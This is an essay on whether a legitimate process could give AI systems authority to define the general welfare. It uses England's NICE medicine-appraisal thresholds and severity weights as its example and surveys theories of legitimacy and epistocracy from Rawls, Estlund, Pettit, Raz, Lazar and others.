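# Can AI systems be given authority to define the general welfare? What a legitimate process can and cannot supply

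## What it would mean for a machine to define the general welfare

The general welfare is the good of a whole community, and people judge the community's collective decisions by whether they serve it. The phrase is best known from the US Constitution, but any government relies on some idea of the general welfare when it raises a tax, builds a road or refuses to pay for a drug. Defining the general welfare means deciding what counts as a benefit, whose benefit counts, and how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. So far, legislatures, ministers, courts and expert bodies have shared that work.

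Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the possibility of giving a machine the authority to define the general welfare. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. They will usually pick one of two budgets and give reasons if asked which would serve the public better. A political community might one day let such a system decide these questions, perhaps after a referendum, with published rules and a right of appeal. Could it rightly do so, and would a fair and properly authorised process be enough to make it right? People who argue about this often misunderstand each other, because "letting AI decide" can mean several different things.

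### Five jobs in one health budget

Spending on medicines in England makes a useful example, since the people who run it publish much of their reasoning. The National Health Service cannot buy every treatment, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body, advises it on which ones are worth the money. NICE counts health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of perfect health, or an equivalent mix of longer life and better life. As NICE (2025) explains, the basic test is a price per QALY:

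cost per QALY gained = extra cost compared with current care ÷ extra QALYs compared with current care

A medicine normally passes if this figure stays within a range that NICE calls its threshold. The decision involves five tasks: defining welfare, measuring it, forecasting how a treatment will affect it, choosing how to promote it, and applying the result to one person.

Somebody has to define welfare before the division means anything. NICE's *Our principles* commits its committees to balancing the most overall benefit against fairness and individual choice. NICE counts the needs of patients who can't yet be identified but would go without if the money went elsewhere. For that reason, it does not follow the "rule of rescue", the wish to save an identifiable person whatever the cost. It also does not change its approach when a patient's own behaviour may have caused the illness. It does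 give extra weight to severe illness. On one of its two tests of severity, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if patients stand to lose between 12 and 18 QALYs to their condition, and by 1.7 if they stand to lose 18 or more.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a medicine costs £16,000 more per patient than current care and adds half a QALY, which works out at £32,000 per QALY. That is above the threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000 used until April 2026, but within the current range of £25,000 to £35,000. Applying the lower severity weight of 1.2 reduces the cost per QALY to about £26,700, and the higher weight of 1.7 reduces it to about £18,800. How ill the patients are is a fact, but the choice to multiply their benefit by 1.7, rather than by 1.2 or 3, is a judgment about whose gains matter more.

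Britain already has a dispute over who should make that judgment, even without any AI. In March 2026 ministers took a power to set the threshold themselves. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) argues that the threshold is "a decision for the elected government" because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, while NICE keeps control of its other methods. But those methods include the severity weights, which also set some people's gains against other people's losses. Politicians and an expert body therefore share the job of defining the general welfare, and the expert body makes value judgments as well as factual ones.

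Measuring welfare means finding out how well people are doing, given some definition of doing well. NICE relies on a questionnaire called EQ-5D-5L, which asks people to rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels. A formula then turns the answers into one number. Cooper explains in *Better data for better decisions* that the formula comes from asking members of the public how good or bad various states of health would be. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports interviews with 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states of health by saying how many years of life they would give up to avoid them. The worst state scored −0.567, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Anxiety and depression lowered the score more than in the previous British formula, from the 1990s.

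This technical exercise affects how money is spent. NICE reports that when researchers reran 39 past decisions with the new formula, the median price per QALY of cancer medicines fell by 12 per cent. For medicines that improve life without extending it, in conditions other than cancer, the median rose by 59 per cent. NICE pays for the QALYs a new medicine adds over the old treatment. The new formula raised the estimated QALYs under both, and where it raised the old treatment's figure more, the medicine added fewer QALYs and the price of each went up. The 59 per cent estimate rests on only 11 figures from 10 appraisals, and NICE warns against generalising from it. Still, if the invented medicine belonged to that group and moved with the median, its price would rise from £32,000 to about £51,000 per QALY, and it would fail. Asking the general public rather than the patients who live with a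 condition was also a choice about whose view of a bad life should count. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new formula, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association.

Forecasting is a different kind of task, because events can prove a forecast wrong. To work out severity, for instance, analysts estimate how many QALYs patients can expect over the rest of their lives under current care. They compare this with what people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect, as *Calculating severity shortfall for NICE evaluations* sets out. If the evidence on a medicine is thin, a NICE committee can recommend it on condition that someone collects more data, and review it later, but no such data could show that 1.7 was the wrong weight.

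The next step is choosing the means. Once the aim is fixed and the estimates are made, a committee recommends or rejects the medicine. NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five. The last step is applying the rule to a particular patient, who may have two illnesses or prefer a shorter life without the side effects. NICE allows for this by supporting decisions that doctor and patient make together.

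An AI system could take on any of the five tasks. Most of the plausible claims for machine competence concern forecasting and choosing means. A program that forecasts survival better than any committee would be valuable, but its success would not help determine how much a year of a dying patient's life should weigh against a year of a depressed patient's. The hard question concerns defining the general welfare and the part of measuring it that involves choices of definition.

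### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a job a machine does matters as much as which job it is. Engineers have worked with this idea for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a designer should first ask which type of function to automate, such as gathering information or selecting an action, and then how far to automate it. Public decisions can be classified by type and degree in the same way, and four degrees are enough.

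A system that advises on the severity weight, for example, might report to ministers what weight people appear to favour and what each option would cost, and ministers would then decide. A system that proposes puts forward a weight of, say, 1.5, which takes effect only if ministers adopt it. A system that decides subject to human veto sets the weight, which takes effect unless someone with the power to veto it does so in time. A system that decides finally sets a weight that no official or court may replace.

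An AI system's decision subject to veto differs from a proposal in that it takes effect unless people act to stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts AI systems by the role left to the user, lists as an open problem how to keep users from drifting into meaningless approvals when a system asks for them only at certain moments. If nobody has the time or knowledge to use a veto, the system's decision is close to final. Even advice can become close to final if officials always follow it.

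These scales are limited when people apply them to politics, because they describe how much control a machine's user keeps. The user here is the ministry, not the patient who does not get the medicine. A minister could keep a full veto over the severity weight and the patient would still have no say in it.

The question of a machine's authority to define welfare is therefore most pressing when its definition is final or stands unless people veto it. Proposing a definition is a borderline case that depends on whether the people who receive the proposal really examine it. A machine's advice about the definition seems no more troubling in principle than advice from a philosopher or an economist. A health threshold is also only one part of the general welfare. A machine that defined all of it would have to weigh health against schools, defence and lower taxes, and today's taxpayers against people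 not yet born.

### The choices people make first

A language model already has leanings when it is asked to define the general welfare, and people helped shape all of them. Its training begins with text that people wrote. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual sequence: developers train the model to predict text, then train it on selected example answers, and then adjust it according to which of several answers raters prefer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) explains that in this last step, annotators mark the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices and score new answers accordingly. Some developers have an AI system do part of the rating, which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) counts among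 the standard methods, and they may also give that system written guidelines on what a good answer looks like. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked when models' stances on value-laden topics formed during these later stages, and found that the example answers mostly set them. Training on widely used preference data then changed the stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values, but preference data built with a sharper contrast could override what the examples had set. So the people who pick the examples, instruct the raters or write the guidelines make choices about values before anyone asks the model about the general welfare.

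*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that people hold the power of an automated decision system, even when we say "the machine decides". They include those who use the system to make decisions and the specialists and firms who design and deploy it. On this account, each of them needs a justification for the power they hold over the people affected. A ministry that let a language model set the severity weight would be giving the model's developer some power over that choice.

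### Authority, legitimacy and the belief in legitimacy

Authority is the right to make decisions that bind others. It differs from power, which is the ability to impose decisions, and from knowledge, which qualifies a person to advise on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that a state may be an effective authority, claiming the right to rule and having most people go along, without having that right. Software could end up in the same position simply because everyone got used to following it.

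Legitimacy is the moral property that makes an exercise of political power rightful, whatever people think of it. Philosophers disagree about its source, and the main candidates include consent, fair procedure and good results. Legitimacy differs from getting the answer right. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that writers on automated decisions keep confusing it with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency, which all concern how well someone uses power and do not explain why that person should have it. A stranger who worked out a better severity weight than NICE's would have a good case for being heard but no right to impose the number. Legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, which is how most people regard a properly passed law that they think unfair.

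Perceived legitimacy is the belief among the people governed that a decision or decision-maker is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense, as many social scientists do. Surveys can measure this belief but can't show that it is true. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron both enjoyed public respect until their misconduct came to light. They expect perceived and actual legitimacy to differ more often with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation seems objective, and firms often keep the workings secret.

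The UK government consulted on its plan for the NICE threshold and received 203 complete responses. Of these, 76 per cent objected to freeing NICE from its duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction, and many respondents feared political interference. The government went ahead. The responses came from people who chose to reply, so they do not show what the public thought. But even if a perfect poll had found nine people in ten for or against the plan, anyone arguing that ministers do or do not have the right to set the threshold would still need a premise about why public approval matters and how much.

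Some theorists don't accept such a clean separation. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. This test demands more than that people believe in the power's legitimacy, but it is less detached from their beliefs than a purely moral test. On a view like his, surveys of what people think could justify power would be relevant evidence, but only because of the theory, which no survey can establish. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public belief may serve as a rough guide where people are well placed to judge, and that it matters in practice because a system the public rejects is hard to keep running.

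Political scientists also divide the grounds of legitimacy by the stage of government they apply to. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain three kinds of legitimacy with the European Union in mind. Input legitimacy depends on citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process in between is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open. Output legitimacy depends on whether policies bring good results. Many writers hold that strong input can make up for weak output, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood argue that good throughput cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad throughput can undermine both. If they are right, a developer who published every guideline and opened the whole process to inspection would have done something necessary, but citizens might still have no say over the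 severity weight.

### What evidence can contribute

To claim that a community may let a machine define its welfare, one needs a moral premise about the conditions under which anyone may hold such power, and a factual premise that this machine in this institution meets them. Philosophical argument can show that a condition in the moral premise is too weak, because it would also license rulers whom nobody accepts, or too strong, because no existing government satisfies it. Theorems about voting and about rules for adding up welfare are narrower but more certain. They prove that some sets of attractive conditions cannot all be met at once, by people or by machines, but argument is still needed to decide which condition to drop.

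The rest of the evidence bears mainly on the factual premise. Tests of language models can show whether a model gives the same verdict when the wording changes, and whose opinions its verdicts resemble. Flawless results would remove one objection to giving a model authority, but they would not be a reason to give it authority. In experiments, researchers can give groups of people a real part in a procedure and observe what they decide and whether the losers accept it, though usually on a small scale and with little at stake. Surveys reach more people and measure perceived legitimacy. Records of public programmes are more realistic than experiments because officials used software on people who could lose money or liberty, but in most of these programmes the software did something other than define the general welfare. Courts settle who may decide under the law of one country, but a power can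 be legal even if nobody ought to have it.

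## What a fair procedure adds to a decision

People often defend an unpopular decision by saying that the process was fair. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave three examples that help show how far this defence can go. When two people share a cake, one cuts it and the other takes the first slice. Both know beforehand that equal shares are fair, and the procedure reliably produces them because a cutter who wants a big slice has to cut evenly. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the guilty and free the innocent, but no set of rules can guarantee it. In a fair lottery, no ticket holder has a better claim to the prize than any other before the draw, and whoever wins has won fairly if the organisers followed the rules. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, because the process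 alone makes the result right.

A decision about the general welfare is not much like the cake, because nobody has a procedure that is sure to produce the right severity weight for NICE to use. It is like a trial in that some standard exists apart from the procedure. A weight that counted the gains of one ethnic group at half the value of everyone else's would be wrong however many people voted for it. But it is hard to believe that the same standard makes 1.7 right and 1.6 wrong. Within a range of defensible weights, a community's best defense of its figure may be that it chose the figure fairly. People will also disagree about where that range ends.

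Rawls's examples concern whether a result is just, not whether it is legitimate. A court that convicts an innocent person after a proper trial has made a mistake, but it had the right to give a verdict. Most theories of democratic legitimacy are attempts to explain how a procedure can bind people even when it produces the wrong result.

The lottery also shows why the procedure has to take place. If the organisers never hold the draw, a forecast of who would have won gives nobody a claim to the prize. A government might use a language model to predict what the public would decide after a long and careful discussion. The philosopher Joshua Cohen has argued that an outcome is legitimate if free and equal people would agree to it after reasoning together. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that what people would agree to in an ideal discussion is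 a standard independent of any discussion they actually hold. The model's prediction, like a jury's verdict, could then be right or wrong by an independent standard. Its defenders would have to show that it was accurate, and they could not claim the authority of a discussion that never happened.

### Why not toss a coin?

The simplest account of democratic legitimacy is that a majority decision binds people because majority rule is fair. Estlund objects that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well. He writes of tossing a coin to settle a disagreement between two options, "Nothing could be fairer." Yet he assumes that people would have no strong reason to obey a government that chose its policies this way, and that it would have little justification for forcing them to. If a vote does better than a coin toss, it must have some merit besides fairness.

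One answer is that citizens in a democracy discuss the options before they vote. Estlund replies with what he calls a post-deliberative coin flip, which gives every option that has any support after the debate the same chance of winning. Suppose 1,000 people debate the severity weight, after which 600 favour 1.7, 390 favour 1.2 and 10 favour 5. A majority vote would select 1.7, but under the coin flip 5 would win one time in three. Drawing one citizen's name and adopting that person's choice would instead give 5 one chance in a hundred. Estlund argues that the coin flip is perfectly fair, and in one respect fairer than a vote, because being unpopular doesn't lower an option's chance of winning. Most people would still reject it, and Estlund thinks this is because voting after a debate has some tendency to find good answers, which the coin flip lacks.

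Estlund thinks a defender of procedure cannot fall back on saying that debate matters because it lets the better reasons win, even without claiming that the outcome is correct by any outside standard. Calling some reasons better means judging them by a standard that the procedure did not create, so the defender is no longer relying on procedure alone.

The same objection applies to an impartial machine. A language model that favoured nobody and applied published rules consistently would be fair in the way a coin is fair. If that kind of fairness were enough, a community could just as well let a random number generator set the severity weight. Supporters of the model would have to argue either that its answers are better than random ones or that it has a relation to the citizens that a coin cannot have.

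Pure proceduralists hold that a decision's legitimacy depends only on how it was made. Their best reply to Estlund is that his idea of fairness is too thin. A coin flip gives everyone equal influence only in the sense that nobody has any, whereas a vote gives each person an equal share in deciding and tends to select what most people think best. They also argue that citizens will never agree on a standard for judging outcomes, so legitimacy can rest only on a fair way of settling disputes. Jeremy Waldron is a prominent defender of this argument. Estlund answers that if a basis for authority is unacceptable whenever people can reasonably object to it, and reasonable disagreement goes as deep as Waldron says, then fair procedures are unacceptable too. Waldron could reply that a procedure may be justifiable even to people who reasonably reject it, but he would then have to explain what "justifiable"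 means.

### Equal standing and shared control

Thomas Christiano develops the idea of equal influence by arguing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals. Citizens must be able to see for themselves that they have the same standing as everyone else. A procedure can provide this equal standing whether or not it leads to good decisions. Estlund disagrees with this kind of theory, but he grants that theories based on the value of an equal role have an advantage, because their defenders don't have to show that democracies make good decisions.

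An AI system could meet part of Christiano's condition by giving a healthy year the same value whoever lived it, under a rule anyone could inspect. But citizens would have had no part in deciding to count healthy years, or to count them the same for a child and a ninety-year-old. A machine can treat people equally as recipients of benefits without giving them an equal say in what counts as a benefit. Christiano's full condition requires that every citizen have an equal and visible part in defining the general welfare, which rules out giving a machine final authority.

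Two other philosophers, Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny, defend democracy as a way to keep some citizens from being subordinate to the decisions of others. This is a weaker reply to the coin-flip objection, since a coin flip doesn't subordinate anyone to anyone else. A machine that no person controlled would also keep citizens from being subordinate to one another, because all of them would be equally far from power. Present systems are not like this, since developers and ministries make choices that shape a model's output. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that an agent very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act differently, and is not under anyone else's effective control. By that test, a machine outside human control would, unlike a coin, very likely have power over the citizens itself.

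Philip Pettit addresses this possibility with an account based on freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody is at the mercy of a power they do not control. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) summarises his account as requiring that all citizens have equal access to a system of influence over the government, and that this system push the government in a direction they all welcome. Pettit adds the test that people whose wishes are frustrated by a policy should be able to regard it as just tough luck, rather than as a sign that someone else's will is in charge.

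A patient might be unable to get a medicine because the severity weight is 1.2. If she and everyone else had equal control over the process that set the weight, she could see the result as tough luck. If the weight came from a language model whose developer had picked the example answers, she could point to particular people whose views had counted for more than hers. The loser of a coin toss can also say "tough luck", so the test works only together with the requirement of shared control.

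On Pettit's view, a state that imposes its order in the wrong way is illegitimate, however just the order is. An AI system that defined welfare perfectly would therefore be illegitimate if citizens did not share control over it. A system whose decisions can be vetoed could be legitimate, but only if citizens have equal control over whoever holds the veto, in practice as well as on paper.

### Discussion among the people affected

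Jürgen Habermas bases legitimacy on discussion. He holds that a rule is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational exchange of reasons. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also holds that a decision is legitimate only if people actually take part in the process that justifies it. He thinks democratic discussion has its authority partly because citizens expect it to produce results of reasonable quality. The procedure therefore gives people access to the decision and tests the reasons on each side.

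Scholars disagree about how far Habermas believes in standards outside the procedure. Estlund has accused him of "political nihilism", roughly the view that political questions have no better or worse answers apart from the procedure. Trejo-Mathys, in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, argues that the charge is false and rests on a misreading. On either interpretation, an AI system could not stand in for the participants. It could translate, summarise submissions or point out an argument that everyone had missed, and an administration could use it to carry out what the participants had decided. But if a model generated the objections that patients, carers and taxpayers might raise and then answered them itself, nobody would have agreed to anything. Habermas's account is also hard for human institutions to satisfy, since a decision about the general welfare affects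 young children and people not yet born, who cannot take part.

Fabienne Peter, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, has defended a view she calls pure epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). On this view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from democratic deliberation that is politically and epistemically fair, whether or not it meets any outside standard of correctness. Epistemic fairness depends on such things as how inclusive the process is and how thoroughly participants have criticised the claims behind a proposal. Peter values democratic procedures because they respect the variety of people's values and because citizens learn from making decisions together.

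That gives Peter a reply to the coin-flip objection that does not depend on correct outcomes. Flipping a coin after deliberation still cuts off inquiry and leaves the final step to chance. For an AI system, the condition is that nobody gives its claims special weight merely because they came from an AI. A model could produce the finding that most people would give up more years of life to avoid depression than to avoid pain, and other participants could dispute it, though this would be harder if they could not tell how the model had reached it. If officials accepted the model's findings without question, it would have the kind of unjustified privilege that Peter thinks can undermine legitimacy. The decision itself would still have to come out of the deliberation.

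Peter's more recent work allows more room for expertise. According to Rubel and colleagues, she now thinks that when people can establish what ought to be done, a decision is legitimate because it reflects that knowledge, and otherwise because of how it settles conflicts between citizens' valid claims. She worries that legitimacy would be too arbitrary if it came from people's wills alone, because people sometimes want things for no good reason. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* defends the will-based view against that worry, using "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are very odd but perfectly consistent, as a test case.

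Rubel and colleagues accept that both knowledge and citizens' wills matter, but they doubt that a vote can simply settle what knowledge cannot. Their example is abortion, where a vote may produce a truce without giving the losing side a reason to accept the result as right. A machine's case for authority is stronger on Peter's later view than on her earlier one, but not for many welfare decisions, because she expects most political questions to lack a clearly established answer. A forecast of survival might settle part of a decision about a new cancer medicine, but choosing how much weight to give severity would still require a process that deals fairly with conflicting claims.

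### What everyone could accept

In his later work, Rawls ties legitimacy to what can be justified to citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality. His liberal principle of legitimacy holds that political power is legitimate only when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse for reasons they share. It applies chiefly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. The severity weight is probably neither, so not everyone has to be able to endorse a weight of 1.7. A law that gave a machine the final word on the general welfare would be much closer to a constitutional essential, because it would change who governs.

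Philosophers read the principle in different ways, which set different requirements for an AI system. On a common reading, decisions about essentials must rest on substantive reasons that all reasonable people can be expected to accept. A system that defined welfare as pleasure and the absence of pain would fail this test, since many reasonable citizens think that faith, family or achievement matters for its own sake. Peter has proposed a procedural reading, which requires only that citizens share reasons for the decision-making process. A system could then pass even if many people thought its definition mistaken. Gerald Gaus and others hold that people need not share reasons if each can support the same decision on their own grounds. An AI system might be good at finding proposals of that kind, but that would not show that it should make the decision.

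A well-known difficulty with the liberal principle is that, if reasonable people have to agree on substance, the theory either counts very few people as reasonable or allows political power in very few areas. The procedural reading reduces this difficulty, but its defenders must then say which processes reasonable people could accept.

Estlund keeps the idea of acceptability and adds a requirement about results, in a view he calls epistemic proceduralism. In his 1997 statement, a legitimate procedure has to be fair, and it must be possible to hold, in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens, that it is the best at finding right answers among the procedures that do better than chance. He later relaxed "the best" to "the best (or close to it)" and referred to all qualified points of view instead of all reasonable citizens. A coin toss fails this test because it does no better than chance.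 Individual decisions need not be right, though. A citizen who loses a vote may think the majority made a moral mistake and still have a duty to comply, much as people accept that a jury's verdict stands.

Estlund rejects theories on which only correct decisions are legitimate. He traces one such theory to Rousseau, who thought that an outvoted citizen should conclude that she had been wrong about the common good. Estlund objects that no one should have to surrender her moral judgment in that way. He also thinks that such theories leave too many ordinary laws without authority, since even a good democracy is bound to make many mistaken laws.

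Estlund acknowledges that he knows of no widely accepted moral principle that implies the duty to obey a mistaken decision, so he argues for it by analogy. If people have a reason to accept a fair procedure when only their interests conflict, he argues, then when they disagree about a moral question they have a similar reason to accept a fair procedure with some tendency to be right. The analogy will not persuade someone who doubts the claim about conflicting interests.

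It is also hard to show that a procedure is the best available. Gaus challenged Estlund to explain why majority voting is better than "Queen for a Day", in which a citizen chosen by lot rules for a while. Voting may be right more often, but a random ruler might sometimes be unusually wise and sometimes dreadful. Gaus thinks reasonable people could disagree about how to weigh the disasters against the successes, in which case Estlund's own test would not let him rank voting higher. Estlund replied that nobody had studied the matter and that he saw no quick way to settle it. If philosophers cannot settle whether a vote is better than a random ruler, comparing a vote with a language model will be at least as hard.

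On Estlund's account, an AI decision-maker would have to do better than chance at defining welfare and about as well as any alternative, and the case for believing this would have to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The first two requirements don't exclude a machine, although it is unclear how anyone would measure its success rate on a question like the severity weight. The acceptability requirement is harder to meet, and Estlund's case against rule by experts rests on it.

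Joseph Raz's service conception of authority gives procedure a much smaller role. Raz holds that the normal way to establish someone's authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. A legitimate authority's directive replaces some of your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a wildlife tour guide who knows when the group has to move away from dangerous animals, and whose instruction to do so should end the discussion.

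A fair process matters to Raz only so far as it helps an authority do this job. In principle a machine could qualify on some questions and not others. It might have authority over the dose of a drug but not over the severity weight. The tour guide's authority is easy to accept because the tourists already agree that they want to see the animals and get home safely. When the question is what the community should want, the machine's defenders would first have to say which reasons its citizens already have, which is a large part of what the citizens disagree about.

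### For what ends, in what way and by whom

Lazar applies these debates to computing. His "automatic authorities" are automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining much of what they may know, what they may have and what options they have. He thinks anyone who holds such power has to answer three questions: what the power is for, how it is exercised and who holds it.

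He thinks good ends are not enough, because power threatens freedom, equality and collective self-government even when its holder means well. A ruler who acts for the good of the people but is free to stop doing so leaves them exposed to interference. The use of power therefore needs constraints like those of the rule of law. Decisions should be consistent and treat like cases alike. People should be able to understand and contest them, and there should be some way to review and remove those who abuse their power.

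An AI system that sets the severity weight could do all of this perfectly. It could publish its reasons, treat like cases alike and hear appeals, and an independent panel could have it switched off for misconduct. A patient could still ask why this system, and the company that trained it, should set the weight at all, and even a complete account of how well the system follows its rules would not answer her question.

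Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it lacks authority to govern because the company gave it its position unilaterally. He makes a similar point about contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apps that logged who had been near whom might have worked best if they fed into the manual tracing that health authorities were doing, though this would have reduced privacy. The apps could work properly on most phones only through a system designed by Google and Apple, and the two firms chose a decentralised version that could not support manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that decision.

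He also argues that the usual theories define authority too narrowly, as a right to make laws and force people to obey. He imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers remove the options they disapprove of. Nobody there can break a rule, so nobody needs to be forced, but it still makes sense to ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. A definition of welfare often works like this. When a medicine fails the cost test, the health service does not offer it, and no patient is coerced. A theory that applied only to coercion would miss much of the power an AI system could exercise by defining welfare.

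On the question of who may decide, Lazar holds that authority must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. On his view, the process by which people choose who decides does supply authority, and the decider's good conduct afterwards cannot replace it. Followers of Raz would disagree, since they think a system that reliably served people's reasons would have authority without a vote. Lazar says that he cannot defend his framework at length, and he allows that a grave emergency may sometimes justify unaccountable power. If he is right, the next question is whether a community can hand over something as basic as the definition of its own welfare.

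An AI system that defined the general welfare would face a different condition on each account:

| Account | What an AI decision-maker would have to satisfy | Could a machine meet it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas | The people affected take part in the discussion that justifies the definition | Not as a substitute for them, though it could assist |
| Peter, earlier view | The definition comes from democratic deliberation with fair conditions of inquiry | Not as the decider, though it could contribute claims that others can challenge |
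| Estlund | The procedure is fair and about the best available at finding right answers, on grounds acceptable to all qualified points of view | Perhaps, but a good record would not be enough |
| Christiano | Every citizen has an equal and visible part in making the definition | Not if the machine has the final word |
| Pettit | Citizens share control over the definition equally | Only if they keep real control over the machine |
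| Rawls | All reasonable citizens can endorse the constitutional rule that gives the machine its role | Perhaps for limited tasks, with much more doubt about the whole of welfare |
| Raz | People act better on the reasons they already have by following the machine | Yes, one question at a time |
| Lazar | The ends are justified, the procedures are sound and the community has authorised the machine democratically | Perhaps, if a community can delegate this decision |

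## The argument that better judgment gives a right to rule

If an AI system understood the general welfare better than any minister or committee, many people would take that as a good reason to put it in charge. Plato argued in much the same way for rule by philosophers. Estlund calls rule by those who are most likely to decide correctly "epistocracy", and he set out the argument for it in order to show where it goes wrong. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates that argument in four steps:

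1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on the procedure.
2. In any society, some people have better access to that standard than everyone else.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority to decide.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with those people.

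Estlund had in mind a stable group of generally superior people who would rule on everything. Danaher follows another philosopher, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in allowing that a judge might be better only on some decisions or only for a time. The argument can then be extended to machines by replacing "some people" with "some AI system". Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, considers the boldest version, in which an AI is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, whether they decide alone or together.

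Danaher's subject is "algocracy", which he uses to mean any system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part. This is broader than rule by a machine. A tax office could be an algocracy if software chose whom to audit, even if an official had to approve each audit.

### Is there a better judge?

The argument's first step holds for some questions about welfare and is doubtful for others. If some severity weights are plainly wrong and several others are defensible, a machine with perfect judgment could rule out the wrong ones, but its judgment would give it no special claim to choose among the rest.

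The second step is hard to confirm even if machines can grasp moral reasons. Danaher cites research in which algorithms made better predictions than human experts in certain fields, but nobody can check a definition of welfare against events the way they can check a prediction. Scoring a system's severity weights would require a list of correct weights, and whoever wrote that list would already have defined that part of welfare.

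Supporters of the machine could reply that people often recognise good judgment they could not have produced. A student who would never have found a proof can still see that it works. A machine might likewise find an argument about severity that doctors, patients and taxpayers all found convincing. But then they could adopt the weight themselves because of the argument, and the machine would need no authority over them.

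A machine would also have to do better than people thinking together, not just better than the cleverest of them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group that deliberates can outperform individual experts, however capable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that her argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind. Her argument may therefore not apply when one mind is quite unlike the others.

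Critics of epistocracy often object that each person is the best judge of her own interests, which is sometimes plainly false. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* recommends the more modest principle that people should be included in deliberations over their interests. A woman with chronic pain may be wrong about which treatment would help her, but a discussion that leaves her out may miss how the pain affects her daily life. An AI system could interview her, and thousands of others, more thoroughly than any committee has time to. Whether an interview counts as including her in the deliberation is disputable. If it does, the principle requires the system to get her testimony but doesn't establish that she needs a vote.

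### Being right and being in charge

Estlund's best-known reply addresses the third step. He calls the mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". As Rost reports his argument, superior knowledge does not automatically give anyone legitimate authority. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat for dinner, and he would be wise to listen to her, but she has no right to make him eat it.

The fallacy is easy to miss because people do obey some experts, such as surgeons and pilots. But the patient agreed to the operation, and the law gives the pilot command of the aircraft. Without those arrangements, the surgeon and the pilot would know just as much but have less right to give orders. Raz's account of authority comes closer to the third step because it holds that a person's reliability can give others a reason to obey, though only on questions where that person is reliable.

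Estlund argues that experts may rule only if the case for their rule is acceptable to every qualified point of view. As Danaher summarizes this requirement, the reasons behind a procedure must be accessible and comprehensible to the people who live under it. People can reasonably be suspicious of who is on any list of the wise and of what prejudices they bring with their knowledge. With an AI system, citizens would have to accept that a particular model from a particular developer judges their welfare better than they do.

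Thomas Mulligan, in a paper for *Social Theory and Practice*, replies that the kind of objection Estlund relies on would rule out every plausible form of government. Reasonable people can object to democracy too, for example because it gives badly informed voters power over everybody else. Mulligan thinks the theory needs a better account of what makes an objection reasonable. A follower of Estlund could answer that equal votes are easier to justify because nobody has to accept a ranking of citizens. This answer works well against giving graduates extra votes, but less well against rule by a machine, because that wouldn't rank some citizens above others.

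Estlund also cannot defend democracy by saying that it never imposes anything on anyone. He has written that the hope of showing that democratic arrangements, as such, keep people from being ruled against their will is a "Holy Grail" of democratic theory, and he thinks no one has found it.

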